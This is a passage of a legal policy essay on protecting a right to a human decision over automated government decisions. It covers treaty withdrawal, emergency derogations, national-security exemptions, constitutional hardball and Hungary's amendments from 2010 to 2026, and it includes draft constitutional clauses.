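The convention does not contain a right to a human decision. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight", suited to the context and the risks, but does not require a person to do the overseeing. Article 14 requires states to give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights a system significantly affects. The non-binding explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard. A state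 could therefore let software stop a benefit or order an eviction and offer an appeal to a person afterwards, which would not preserve officials' power to refuse.

The convention does not cover national defence. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. A government that detained strike organisers as a security threat would use the national security exception first. Each state may also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or to deal with the risks they pose by other means.

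Nobody can take a state to court under the convention. The parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. A state may leave at any time, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a parliament that approved an exit in the spring could be free of the convention by the autumn.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention has 21 signatories but only this one ratification, according to a Council of Europe leaflet.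 It still needs four more, and at least three must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. EU countries take part through the Union, so these three will probably be countries outside it, such as Norway or the United Kingdom.

The convention protects the right itself from repeal less strongly than Article 22 of the GDPR does, but campaigners can still use it. A government that has ratified it will find it awkward to defend a system with no safeguards, and the parties could later negotiate a stronger protocol on human decisions.

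### Why EU law holds more tightly

EU law binds a member state much more tightly than an ordinary treaty does, partly because of how it is enforced. The GDPR takes precedence over national statutes, and the European Commission can sue a government that refuses to comply. In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum seekers. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds.

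The other reason is that a member state cannot withdraw from a single EU regulation. To escape Article 22, a government would have to leave the EU and give up the single market, farm subsidies and its citizens' right to live in other member states. A right is much better protected when it is part of an agreement that a country values for other reasons.

A right that is part of a larger agreement can be lost when a country leaves over something else. Britain lost the protection of EU law this way, and Hungary nearly left the ICC over one visitor. EU law restrains individual member states, but a majority of governments and of the European Parliament can weaken Article 22 for all of them, as the Digital Omnibus proposes. A country that wants to keep the stricter rule may then be unable to. The best protection is therefore a domestic clause and a treaty that cover some of the same decisions,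 so that those decisions stay protected if either is lost.

### Who can send the letter

A right that takes two thirds of two parliaments to repeal is badly protected if one minister can withdraw from the treaty behind it. Countries differ widely on who must approve a withdrawal. Helfer reports the conventional view that an American president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress. In the Netherlands, parliament must approve. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to start the process of leaving the EU. The next month a South African court held that the government had acted unconstitutionally by giving notice that it would leave the ICC without asking parliament, and ordered it to revoke the notice, which it did. The Philippine Supreme Court dismissed a similar challenge in 2021 because the country had already left the ICC, but said that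 a president's power to leave treaties has limits.

Requiring parliament to approve withdrawal from a treaty adds little protection where the government controls parliament, as Orbán's did. Argentina has a stricter rule. Its constitution gives a list of human rights treaties constitutional rank and lets the president denounce one only with the approval of two thirds of all the members of each chamber. The United States adopted a similar rule for one treaty in December 2023, when Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an Act of Congress or the votes of two thirds of the senators present. No president has yet tested that law, and one who did would probably argue that Congress had no power to pass it.

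Such rules must be enforced before the exit takes effect. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, other states can accept a notice signed by the president, prime minister or foreign minister. The convention does not clearly invalidate an exit that breaks the departing state's own constitution, so other governments may well treat the notice as valid. South Africa's court could act in time because the notice had eight months left to run. The AI convention allows three months, so a government could keep appealing until the exit was complete.

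The sample clause can apply its own amendment procedure to treaties:

> 9. The government may not denounce or suspend a treaty that guarantees a right to a human decision unless parliament has approved this by the procedure in paragraph 6. The government must revoke any notice it gives without that approval. Any voter may ask the constitutional court to order this.

A two-thirds vote alone would not have kept Hungary in the ICC, but paragraph 6's requirement of a second vote after an election would have. A country that amends its constitution by referendum can also require one before leaving a treaty, though voters who are angry with a foreign court may be more willing to leave than their representatives are.

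The main objection is that a treaty can change after a country joins. Judges abroad may interpret it in unexpected ways, and domestic voters cannot remove those judges, so a country may reasonably want an easy way out. Parliament can lessen this problem by also requiring two thirds of its members to approve joining, the symmetry that McGinnis and Rappaport recommend for statutes. Paragraph 9 covers only treaties that guarantee this right, so a government could still leave a fishing agreement or an arms treaty in the ordinary way.

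The treaty's exit terms can also help. Many investment treaties forbid states to leave for ten years and then protect existing investments for another ten, because investors would otherwise fear that a government would withdraw once it had their money. A treaty on human decisions could similarly keep the right in force for ten years for anyone who was in detention or receiving a benefit when the state left. It could also delay every exit until after the next general election, whereas Hungary's election fell before its exit date only by chance. Helfer warns that strict exit terms discourage states from joining. But the AI convention has very easy exit terms and had only one ratification after twenty months, so it is not obvious that easy terms attract many members. A few countries that already protect the right could accept strict terms among themselves and let others join later.

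## Emergency powers and how they suspend entrenched rights

A government that cannot repeal the sample clause or leave a treaty may still be able to suspend the rights they protect. Most constitutions let the authorities set some rights aside in a crisis, and so does the covenant that North Korea was unable to leave. Lawyers call this lawful, temporary suspension a derogation. The right stays in the text, and the government does not need the votes before and after an election that repeal would require.

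If a president declares an emergency after a series of bombings and suspends paragraph 1(a) of the sample clause by decree, software may order detentions until the decree lapses. The right then revives, but people detained in the meantime may still be in prison. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, emergency provisions can also concentrate power in the executive and even delay elections. A delay would disrupt paragraph 6, which relies on an election between two votes.

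Whether a government can suspend a new right in an emergency depends on the constitution's emergency article. El Salvador's constitution lists the rights that the authorities may suspend, so a right added later is safe unless someone adds it to the list. South Africa's constitution lists the rights that stay in force, and the government may suspend the rest. In a country like South Africa, drafters who want a right to a human decision to stay in force during an emergency would also have to add it to that list.

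### The rules in two treaties

| | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 4 | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| When a state may derogate | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Whom it must tell | The other parties, immediately, through the UN Secretary-General | The Secretary General of the Council of Europe |
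| How far it may go | As far as the situation strictly requires, without breaking other international law or discriminating solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion | As far as the situation strictly requires, without breaking other international law |
| Rights it may never suspend | Life; freedom from torture and slavery; no prison for breaking a contract; no retroactive criminal law; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and slavery; no punishment without law |

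Under both treaties the state must give its reasons and say when the suspension has ended. The words "strictly required" mean that each measure must be necessary and proportionate. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) the Strasbourg court accepted that Turkey faced a real emergency in its south-east, but held that this did not justify detaining a man for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. The House of Lords in 2004 and the Strasbourg court in 2009 ruled against Britain because British suspects who posed the same threat stayed free.

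### What the protected rights cover

A right to a human decision is on neither list of rights that states must uphold even in an emergency. The right to life gives some of the same protection where lethal force is used. For detention, the best protection comes from the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the covenant. *General Comment 29* (2001) bars a state from using an emergency to take away a detainee's right to have a court rule without delay on whether the detention is lawful. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about the American convention in 1987. If "court" means human judges, a person must still review the case, but only after the software's decision has put someone in detention.

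Decisions about benefits and evictions have less protection. The Strasbourg court held in 2011 that Greece had treated an asylum seeker inhumanly by leaving him destitute on the streets for months, so a state that used software to cut off someone's last income might breach the ban on inhuman treatment, which it can never suspend. But the claimant would have to be destitute first, and the breach would be the destitution itself, whether a person or software had caused it.

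The test of strict necessity may help more than the lists do. A government that replaced its officials with software would have to explain why the crisis required that, which could be hard when an official can sign a detention order in very little time.

### Which states derogate

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), collected nearly 600 derogations by 33 states from the covenant and the European and American conventions. Peru made 264 of them, partly because its constitution limits each emergency to 60 days. To find out which states derogate, the three researchers took the 1,193 country-years from 1977 to 2007 in which a treaty member had an emergency, and compared those with a derogation to those without one.

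Only about a fifth of the states that could have derogated did so. Stable democracies whose courts could review the executive were the most likely to derogate. In separate models, stable democracy and such courts each roughly doubled the odds, and a stable democracy without such courts had about a seventh of the odds of one with them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that governments derogate to reassure their own voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that fears neither has no reason to send a notice and can break the treaty without one.

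The measure of courts records only whether they had the power to review the executive, not whether they used it. The pattern may also have changed, since *Pandemic Pass?* reports that derogations during COVID-19 did not follow it. But if the explanation is right, the rules on derogation mostly bind governments that already face domestic checks.

Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, tested whether governments that derogate, or formally suspend some rights in an emergency, still respect the rights they may never suspend. Democracies behaved no worse than usual during derogations. Autocracies committed more violations of both the rights they could suspend and those they could not, so adding the right to a human decision to the protected list would have helped people least in autocracies, where they needed it most.

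### How constitutions set up emergencies

About 90% of constitutions have emergency provisions, according to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 did so during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The typical constitutional emergency provision makes an emergency easy to declare. In 2017 the head of state could declare one under 81% of these constitutions, up from 59% in 1950, and only 56% required anyone else to approve. The permitted grounds have also widened, with 38% including national disasters, up from 7% in 1950. Provisions for ending an emergency are less thorough, and just 36% of the constitutions set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension. *Permanent Emergency* argues that this gap in design, more than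 weak politicians or judges, explains why emergencies outlast the crises behind them.

Governments usually keep to these lenient rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to more breaches than natural disasters did. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, breaches were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds and where parliament had two chambers. The finding on grounds suggests that a generous emergency article may not keep governments within the law. Even a lawful emergency can last a very long time.

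### El Salvador since March 2022

In late March 2022 gangs killed more than 80 people in El Salvador within days. On 27 March the Legislative Assembly declared a state of exception at the request of President Nayib Bukele. The constitution allows this for 30 days at a time, and the Assembly may renew it if the original circumstances continue. Three quarters of the Assembly's members must vote to suspend the rights of detainees. According to Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026), the suspended guarantees are the right to a defence, the limit on police detention and the privacy of correspondence. Police may hold a suspect for 15 days, instead of 72 hours, before a judge sees the case.

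This procedure is stricter than those in most constitutions, but the Assembly has renewed the emergency 57 times. The latest renewal runs until 27 December 2026. In September, 57 of the 60 members approved the 55th renewal without debate, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). By then the state had detained at least 93,162 people out of a population of about six million, and human rights groups had recorded 570 deaths in custody. *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Mateos, 2026) reports that Amnesty International, which alleges crimes against humanity, put the deaths at 470 in July. Bukele said in 2024 that the state had released about 8,000 innocent people.

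The government credits the emergency with 1,212 days without a homicide, a figure in News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). The murder rate had already fallen from 106 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 18 in 2021, but it then fell much further. Many Salvadorans who had lived under the gangs support the policy, and Bukele won re-election in 2024 with over 80% of the vote. The vice-president said in November 2026 that the emergency would end "when the people want", according to Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026).

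The constitution sets a different test, which is whether the circumstances of March 2022 continue. The government's count of 224 days without a homicide in the first nine months of 2026 suggests that they do not. The renewal decree instead cites drug dealing and attempts to recruit young people. A court could have rejected that reasoning, but the Assembly had replaced all five judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021, ten months before the emergency began.

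People made these arrests, which counts against the argument from leverage. Police associations complained of arrest quotas, but the officers met them. Detentions average about 57 a day, although the pace was much higher in the first months. If an official spent an hour on each file, eight officials could have signed them all. The government could easily have found eight willing people, so a right to a human decision would have slowed it very little. The right would matter more for the arrests themselves if machines could carry them out, since El Salvador needed thousands of police and soldiers willing to take part.

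### Exceptions that need no emergency

Each Salvadoran renewal at least has a date and a recorded vote, while an exclusion for national security has neither. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. No one has to proclaim a crisis, notify anyone or renew the exclusion. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a system built by an intelligence service comes under the act once the police use it for ordinary crime.

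The act also has its own gaps. Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until two people have separately confirmed it. Member states can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where their law considers it disproportionate. Article 23 of the GDPR similarly lets national law restrict Article 22 to protect national security, public security and several other public interests, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

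In Britain, police forces can already delay human involvement until after an automated decision. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also gave them a general exemption from most data rights where national security requires it. A minister's certificate is conclusive evidence that the exemption is required. Someone the certificate directly affects may appeal to a tribunal, but the tribunal can overturn it only if the minister had no reasonable grounds, and many of those affected will never learn that the certificate exists.

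Courts can narrow such exclusions. France argued that EU law did not cover its rules on storing phone and internet records because they served national security. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It allowed blanket storage only against a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited time and under independent review. The judges applied to a permanent exception some of the limits usually placed on emergency powers. They would find that harder with the AI Act, whose exclusion is more explicit.

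Governments have a good reason for some secrecy, since telling a suspect about an investigation can ruin it. This justifies withholding notice from the suspect but not leaving the decision to software, because an officer can sign a secret order as easily as a public one.

### Comparing the defences

Short expiry dates work best where parliament might change its mind, because they force a government to ask again for emergency powers. They have achieved little in El Salvador, where the same party always approves the renewal. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and renewed it six times. It ended the emergency in November 2017, when a new law made versions of several of its powers permanent.

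The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that keeping an emergency in force should take more votes the longer it lasts. A simple majority could sustain it for two or three months, but the next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. In a parliament of 100 members, 50 could block the first vote, and 21 could block a vote at the 80% stage. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe this as letting ever smaller factions of parliament end the emergency.

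Section 37 of South Africa's constitution requires a larger majority to prolong an emergency after its first extension. An emergency lasts 21 days unless extended. The first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and every later one needs 60%. Each extension lasts at most three months and must follow a public debate. No South African government has used the section. In March 2020 the government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. The governing party then held 57.5% of the seats, so a second extension under section 37 would have needed votes from other parties. A state of disaster cannot suspend rights, only limit them in ways that courts may review, so South Africans kept more protection than its length suggests, but the government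 still avoided the rising majority.

Ackerman's highest threshold, 80%, also gives odd results in practice. The Salvadoran government has 95% of the votes and would meet it easily. Ukraine has renewed martial law every few months since Russia's invasion in 2022, typically with 300 to 350 votes in a parliament of 450 seats. The threshold would require 360, so it could have ended the emergency while the country was fighting for its survival. Dozens of Ukrainian seats are vacant, and counting only the members who vote would solve that problem. The Salvadoran government would still meet the threshold, because the opposition has three seats.

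Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, any competent court may rule on whether an emergency or its extension is valid. Article 115g of Germany's Basic Law protects the court itself, providing that nothing in a state of defence, the regime for an armed attack, may impair the work of the Federal Constitutional Court or its judges. Legislatures often lack such protection. By 2017 only 15% of constitutions with emergency provisions barred the government from dissolving the legislature, and Kuwait's rulers have repeatedly dissolved theirs. A rule like Article 115g would not have protected El Salvador's judges, because the Assembly replaced them before it declared the emergency.

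The simplest defence is to name the right as one that nobody may suspend, so that judges don't have to decide how serious a crisis is. The usual drawback is that a government may need the power to suspend a right, but a crisis hardly ever requires breaking the right to a human decision. If a flood stops officials from reviewing benefits, the agency can keep paying them, and one official can order a whole valley to leave. Quarantine is the hardest case. In 2020 Israel's security service tracked infected people's phones, and tens of thousands of Israelis who had apparently been near them received text messages ordering them to isolate. No official could have studied each case in time. The sample clause does not cover confinement at home, and a drafter who added it would need an exception for epidemics.

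The evidence on autocracies suggests that no list of protected rights will stop a ruler whom the courts can no longer restrain. A drafter should still name the right to a human decision in the list, because doing so has little downside, and use the other defences to support it.

### New paragraphs for the sample clause

Paragraph 5 of the sample clause already forbids any law to create another exception, but an emergency article has constitutional rank and a court might let it prevail. The drafter can settle the question expressly:

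> This article applies in war, in any emergency and in matters of national security, whatever any other article provides. In a declared emergency, an official may decide orally if the authority records the decision and the official signs it and gives reasons within 48 hours. One decision may order everyone to leave an area in immediate danger. Paragraph 1(a) does not cover prisoners of war whom the state treats as such under the Geneva Conventions. The permission to decide orally expires 30 days after the declaration. Parliament may renew it for up to 60 days at a time. The first renewal needs a majority of the members voting, the second needs 60% and every later one needs 75%. During a declared emergency, no one may dissolve parliament, hold a vote on amending this article, or change the membership, powers or procedure of the constitutional court. Judges whose terms end must stay until the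 emergency is over. The court must decide any case under this article within 14 days.

Paragraph 10 lets an officer approve an arrest by radio, which gives a government the speed it can plausibly claim to need. The exception for prisoners of war allows an army to hold thousands of surrendering soldiers without a file on each. A government that wants to use this exception must also give the detainees every other protection the Geneva Conventions require. In 2002 the United States refused to treat its detainees at Guantánamo Bay as prisoners of war, so it could not have relied on the exception.

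A government as dominant as El Salvador's could renew the oral procedure indefinitely under paragraph 11, but it would gain only a two-day delay in the paperwork. A named person would still have to approve every detention.

Under paragraph 12, a government that likes its judges could prolong an emergency to keep them in office. An alternative is to let appointments continue if two thirds of parliament approve each one, which suits a country with a strong opposition better than one where a single party holds almost every seat. Paragraph 12 also does not apply if the government relies on an ordinary statute instead of declaring an emergency, as South Africa did in 2020. Paragraph 10's ban on suspending the right would still apply, because it does not depend on a declaration.

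## Constitutional hardball and other ways to defeat a clause without amending it

A government that cannot repeal the sample clause, withdraw from the treaties that support it or suspend it in an emergency can still make it useless without changing its text. Mark Tushnet, an American legal scholar, named one form of this practice in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004).

Tushnet set three conditions for constitutional hardball. Politicians do something that lawyers can defend, sometimes only barely, under accepted constitutional doctrine. Their action breaks an understanding that both sides had taken for granted but never made law. And they believe the stakes are so high that losing could set their cause back permanently. Tushnet expected such behaviour when politicians see a chance to permanently transform the constitutional order.

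The 2016 fight over a seat on the US Supreme Court meets all three conditions. Justice Antonin Scalia died that February, and in March President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland to replace him. The Republican majority in the Senate refused to give Garland a hearing. Donald Trump won the election in November and filled the seat. The refusal was lawful, because the constitution requires the Senate's consent to an appointment but sets no deadline. But by long custom the Senate had considered a president's nominees to the court in reasonable time. At stake was a majority on the court, perhaps for decades. Defenders of the refusal replied that the Senate had often ignored nominees to lower courts, so it had broken no custom. Such disputes are hard to settle because an unwritten rule has no agreed wording.

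Garland could not have won in court, because the senators had broken no rule that judges enforce. A claimant who relies on the sample clause would be in the same position if parliament never appointed the judges to hear her case.

### Do both sides play it?

Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, argued that since at least the mid-1990s Republican officeholders had played hardball more often and more intensely than Democrats. They attributed this partly to outside funders and to safe seats, where politicians mainly worry about a challenger from their own party. Many Republicans also believe that the country has strayed from its original constitution, so they can see breaking a recent custom as a way to restore that constitution. A party that wants a smaller government also loses less from a shutdown.

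Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepted that Republicans had increasingly played hardball but doubted that Democrats had played it much less. He blamed both parties for government shutdowns, one of the main examples used to argue that hardball was asymmetric. Fishkin and Pozen (2019), in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, answered that both sides can play hardball without playing it similarly.

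That logic is sound, but scholars have no agreed way to count acts of hardball, so the result depends on which episodes they include. Fishkin and Pozen also predicted that Democrats would not keep pace. In 2025 Texas redrew its congressional districts mid-decade to gain Republican seats, and California's voters responded by approving a map meant to gain about as many for Democrats, so the gap between the parties' use of hardball may have narrowed.

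Someone drafting a right to a human decision should assume that either side might play constitutional hardball, including the side that passed the right. It is more useful to remove the opportunity for hardball, as *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (Pozen 2019) suggests. For example, politicians cannot manipulate electoral districts if a neutral body draws them, as one does in most countries.

### When amendment itself is the weapon

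David Landau, who co-wrote the narrower test for striking down amendments, used the term "abusive constitutionalism" in his 2013 article *Abusive Constitutionalism* to describe amending or replacing a constitution to make a country significantly less democratic. Governments that do this follow the amendment procedure and change the text, while those playing constitutional hardball leave the text as it is and break the customs around it.

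High thresholds, second votes and courts that review amendments can all obstruct an abusive amendment. They don't help against a government that leaves the clause in place but stops funding the officials who make the decisions, because parliament never votes on the clause.

People can also recognise hardball by the custom it breaks, whereas an abusive amendment may be ordinary in form. Observers have to judge the amendment's effect on democracy, and the government's supporters will judge that effect differently from other observers. Hungary, one of Landau's examples, has since produced a much harder case.

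### Hungary's locks from 2010 to 2026

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Two thirds of the members could amend the constitution without a referendum or a second vote after an election. The coalition removed the four-fifths rule on making a new constitution, then passed one, called the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, five weeks after introducing the text. Two opposition parties boycotted the vote. The Fundamental Law took effect in January 2012.

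The governing coalition also took control of the Constitutional Court. Until 2010 a committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated the judges, so the parties had to agree. The coalition changed the rule so that it could nominate alone, and in 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. It later lengthened the judges' terms from nine years to twelve and abolished the retirement age of 70. By 2013 its nominees were a majority. The coalition had also barred the court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget, after the judges struck down a retroactive tax.

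András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, criticised the government's changes to the judiciary. The new constitution renamed his court and ended his term three and a half years early. A new rule also required the next president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary, which excluded Baka because his 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court ruled in his favour in 2016, but he did not get his post back.

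Fidesz then tried to protect its policies from whoever governed next. The Fundamental Law required a two-thirds vote to pass or change "cardinal laws" on subjects including taxes, pensions, farmland and state property. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in 2011 that elections would become meaningless if a new majority could not change laws on such matters. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) quotes the warning. A Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve a parliament that had not passed one by the end of March, so a council and president loyal to Fidesz could have brought down a new government in its first year.

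The two-thirds rule constrained Fidesz when the party was slightly short of that majority. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in a by-election in 2015. In November 2016 it proposed an amendment against the resettlement of migrants, which got 131 votes, two short of the 133 it needed. It passed a similar amendment in 2018, after winning back the missing seats.

#### The other side wins two thirds

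In Hungary's April 2026 election, a new party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that this nearly mirrored the 2022 election, when Fidesz turned 54% of the vote into 67.8% of the seats. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law in ways that favour the largest party, and PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, found that successive reforms had widened the gap between votes and seats. In 2026 the rules favoured Tisza, which had become the largest party.

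The Fidesz majority had elected President Tamás Sulyok in 2024 for a term running until March 2029. His post is mostly ceremonial, but he signs laws and can send them to the Constitutional Court. Magyar accused him of never standing in the way of Orbán's undemocratic measures and had promised voters he would remove him. Sulyok refused to resign.

Hungary's constitution already had a procedure for impeaching a president, but the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have decided the case with no time limit. Tisza amended the constitution instead. The government published the draft of the 17th amendment on 22 June and allowed five days for comments. On 13 July parliament passed it by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz stayed away, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

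People's Daily's *La Hongrie adopte un amendement constitutionnel autorisant la destitution du président* (2026) describes the amendment as a power to remove a president who refuses to sign an amendment into law. But the clause that removed Sulyok ended the president's term the day after the amendment took effect, whatever he did. Separately, Tisza had vowed to impeach him if he refused to sign.

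Hungary's president signed the amendment ending his own mandate on 18 July, the last day allowed. He said he had "no constitutional means of acting against this amendment", according to Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). Fidesz itself had created this constraint in 2013 when, after a dispute with the Constitutional Court, it limited the judges to checking whether parliament followed the right procedure for an amendment. In August parliament elected András Baka as the new president with 140 votes.

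The amendment also restored the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen, and gave the court back its power over tax and budget laws. It reduced the number of subjects that need a two-thirds vote. Less defensibly, it barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, which affects many Fidesz members but few from Tisza, a new party. Fidesz's parliamentary leader resigned from that post because he could not run at the next election.

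#### Restoring a democracy with the same tool

In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defended the removal as an exceptional step. She argued that Sulyok had signed a 2025 amendment letting a minister suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals without objecting to it, and had become concerned about the rule of law only when his own job was at stake. She conceded that Fidesz had set the precedent with the clause that ended Baka's term.

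Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had opposed many of Orbán's changes. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, they agreed that the government could justify removing Sulyok but objected that it had hardly tried. It referred vaguely to the voters' mandate when it should have listed what he did wrong. According to the committee's June opinion, a detailed justification makes it harder for a future majority with worse motives to cite the case as a precedent.

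Orbán's party now invokes the European standards that it spent years resisting. In October 2026 it gave a visiting delegation from the Venice Commission a legal analysis arguing that the amendment violated those standards, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026). The commission is due to adopt its opinion at its session of 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026). That will be almost five months after Sulyok left office.

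#### What the locks were good for

The barriers to change that Fidesz built in Hungary over sixteen years lasted about three months after its opponents won two thirds of the seats. Fidesz had designed them to constrain a successor with a narrow majority, and they would probably have done so. Poland shows how such barriers can hold. Donald Tusk's coalition won 248 of 460 seats in 2023, well short of the three fifths needed to override a veto, and presidents allied with the previous government have blocked much of its effort to reform the courts. The coalition turned to hardball, declining to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments in the official journal, as the previous government had done in 2016.

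If Hungary's constitution had contained the sample clause, either Fidesz in 2010 or Tisza in 2026 could have repealed it within weeks under the Hungarian procedure. Paragraph 6 requires a two-thirds vote both before and after an election, which would have delayed Fidesz until 2014. Fidesz could still have repealed the clause then, because it won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for two thirds, with about 45% of the vote. If paragraph 6 had also protected the president and the judges, Tisza could not have removed them until after the next election, due in 2030.

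Entrenchment constrains good governments as well as bad ones, which is another argument for reserving the hardest amendment procedure for a few clauses.

The Hungarian results also suggest a change to paragraph 6. In 2010 and 2026, the winners gained a two-thirds majority with little more than half of the vote. Where the electoral system favors the largest party this heavily, the paragraph could require that the parties voting for a repeal together won two thirds of the vote at the last election. No Hungarian government since 2010 has come near that figure, so each would have needed opposition support for a repeal. The drawback is that a party with just over a third of the vote could block a change that everyone else wanted, which is tolerable for a short article on detention but much less so for a whole constitution.

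### Six ways to empty the right

A government without the votes to amend the clause could try several other methods, each of which has a precedent.

**Leaving posts vacant.** American federal employees who lose their jobs can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which needs two of its three members to decide a case. The White House and the Senate left too many seats empty between January 2017 and March 2022, so about 3,800 appeals piled up even though employees kept their right to appeal. Under the sample clause, vacancies among the deciding officials would hurt the government first, because nobody could lawfully order a detention. The government might then cite the shortage as a reason to let software decide. Vacancies on the constitutional court or in the ombudsman's office would do more harm, since claimants need both.

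A government can defeat the clause by cutting the budget for the officials who make the decisions. Between 2010 and 2018 the US Congress cut the Internal Revenue Service's funding by about a fifth after inflation, and the share of individual tax returns it audited fell by almost half, though Congress had not repealed the duty to pay. Legislators can also cut a budget after agreeing to it. Wake Up To Politics' *Playing Constitutional Hardball* describes how Republicans used a rescission, a vote to cancel money already approved, to undo part of a funding deal, after which Democrats doubted whether a new deal would be worth much. Suppose 100 officials each review three proposed benefit cuts a day for 200 days, or 60,000 a year. If the government dismisses half the officials, either 30,000 benefit cuts do not happen or the remaining officials must work twice as fast. The clause requires the government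 to accept fewer benefit cuts, but it will press for faster reviews, and hurried officials are likely to sign whatever the software proposes.

**Moving cases to another body.** Pakistan sent constitutional cases to a new court whose first judges the government had picked. From 2012, the head of Hungary's new courts office, whom parliament had elected with Fidesz's votes, could transfer cases between courts. She moved the corruption trial of a Socialist former deputy mayor of Budapest to the town of Kecskemét. The official reason was that the Budapest courts were overloaded, which was true. Parliament abolished the power in 2013 after criticism from the Venice Commission. A government could likewise give detention decisions to a new agency and staff it with people who will not refuse. The clause as drafted would allow this because the decisions would still be made by human officials.

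**Narrowing who may sue.** Until 2012 anyone in Hungary could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, whether or not it affected them. The Fundamental Law abolished this and limited such requests mainly to the government, a quarter of the members of parliament and the ombudsman. The opposition was too divided to assemble a quarter easily. The change was partly justified, because the court had been receiving far more petitions than it could handle, and individuals gained a new complaint against court rulings that violated their rights. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause lists who may sue, and an ordinary law cannot shorten the list, but it can still charge high fees to sue or make it easy to dissolve an association.

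**Packing the court.** In 1990 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, had Congress enlarge the Supreme Court from five judges to nine by ordinary statute. Argentines called the new majority the "automatic majority". A packed court could leave paragraph 2 untouched and hold that ten seconds is enough time for a human to decide.

A government could try to avoid the clause by calling an automated decision advice. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, arguing that the officials who drew up the list of bases to close had broken the required procedure. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that the list was only a recommendation to the president, so it was not a final decision that courts could review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In the SCHUFA case, a credit-scoring company argued that it merely supplied a score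 and the bank decided, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. A government could also describe a stopped payment as a "pause for verification", or a locked hostel as accommodation.

Each method has innocent uses, and a single instance proves little. Campaigners should look for the following signs, especially if several appear together soon after officials or judges refuse something the government wants.

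| Method | Early sign |
|---|---|
| Vacant posts | Terms expire and nobody has nominated a successor |
| Budget cuts | The number of cases per official rises while the rules stay the same |
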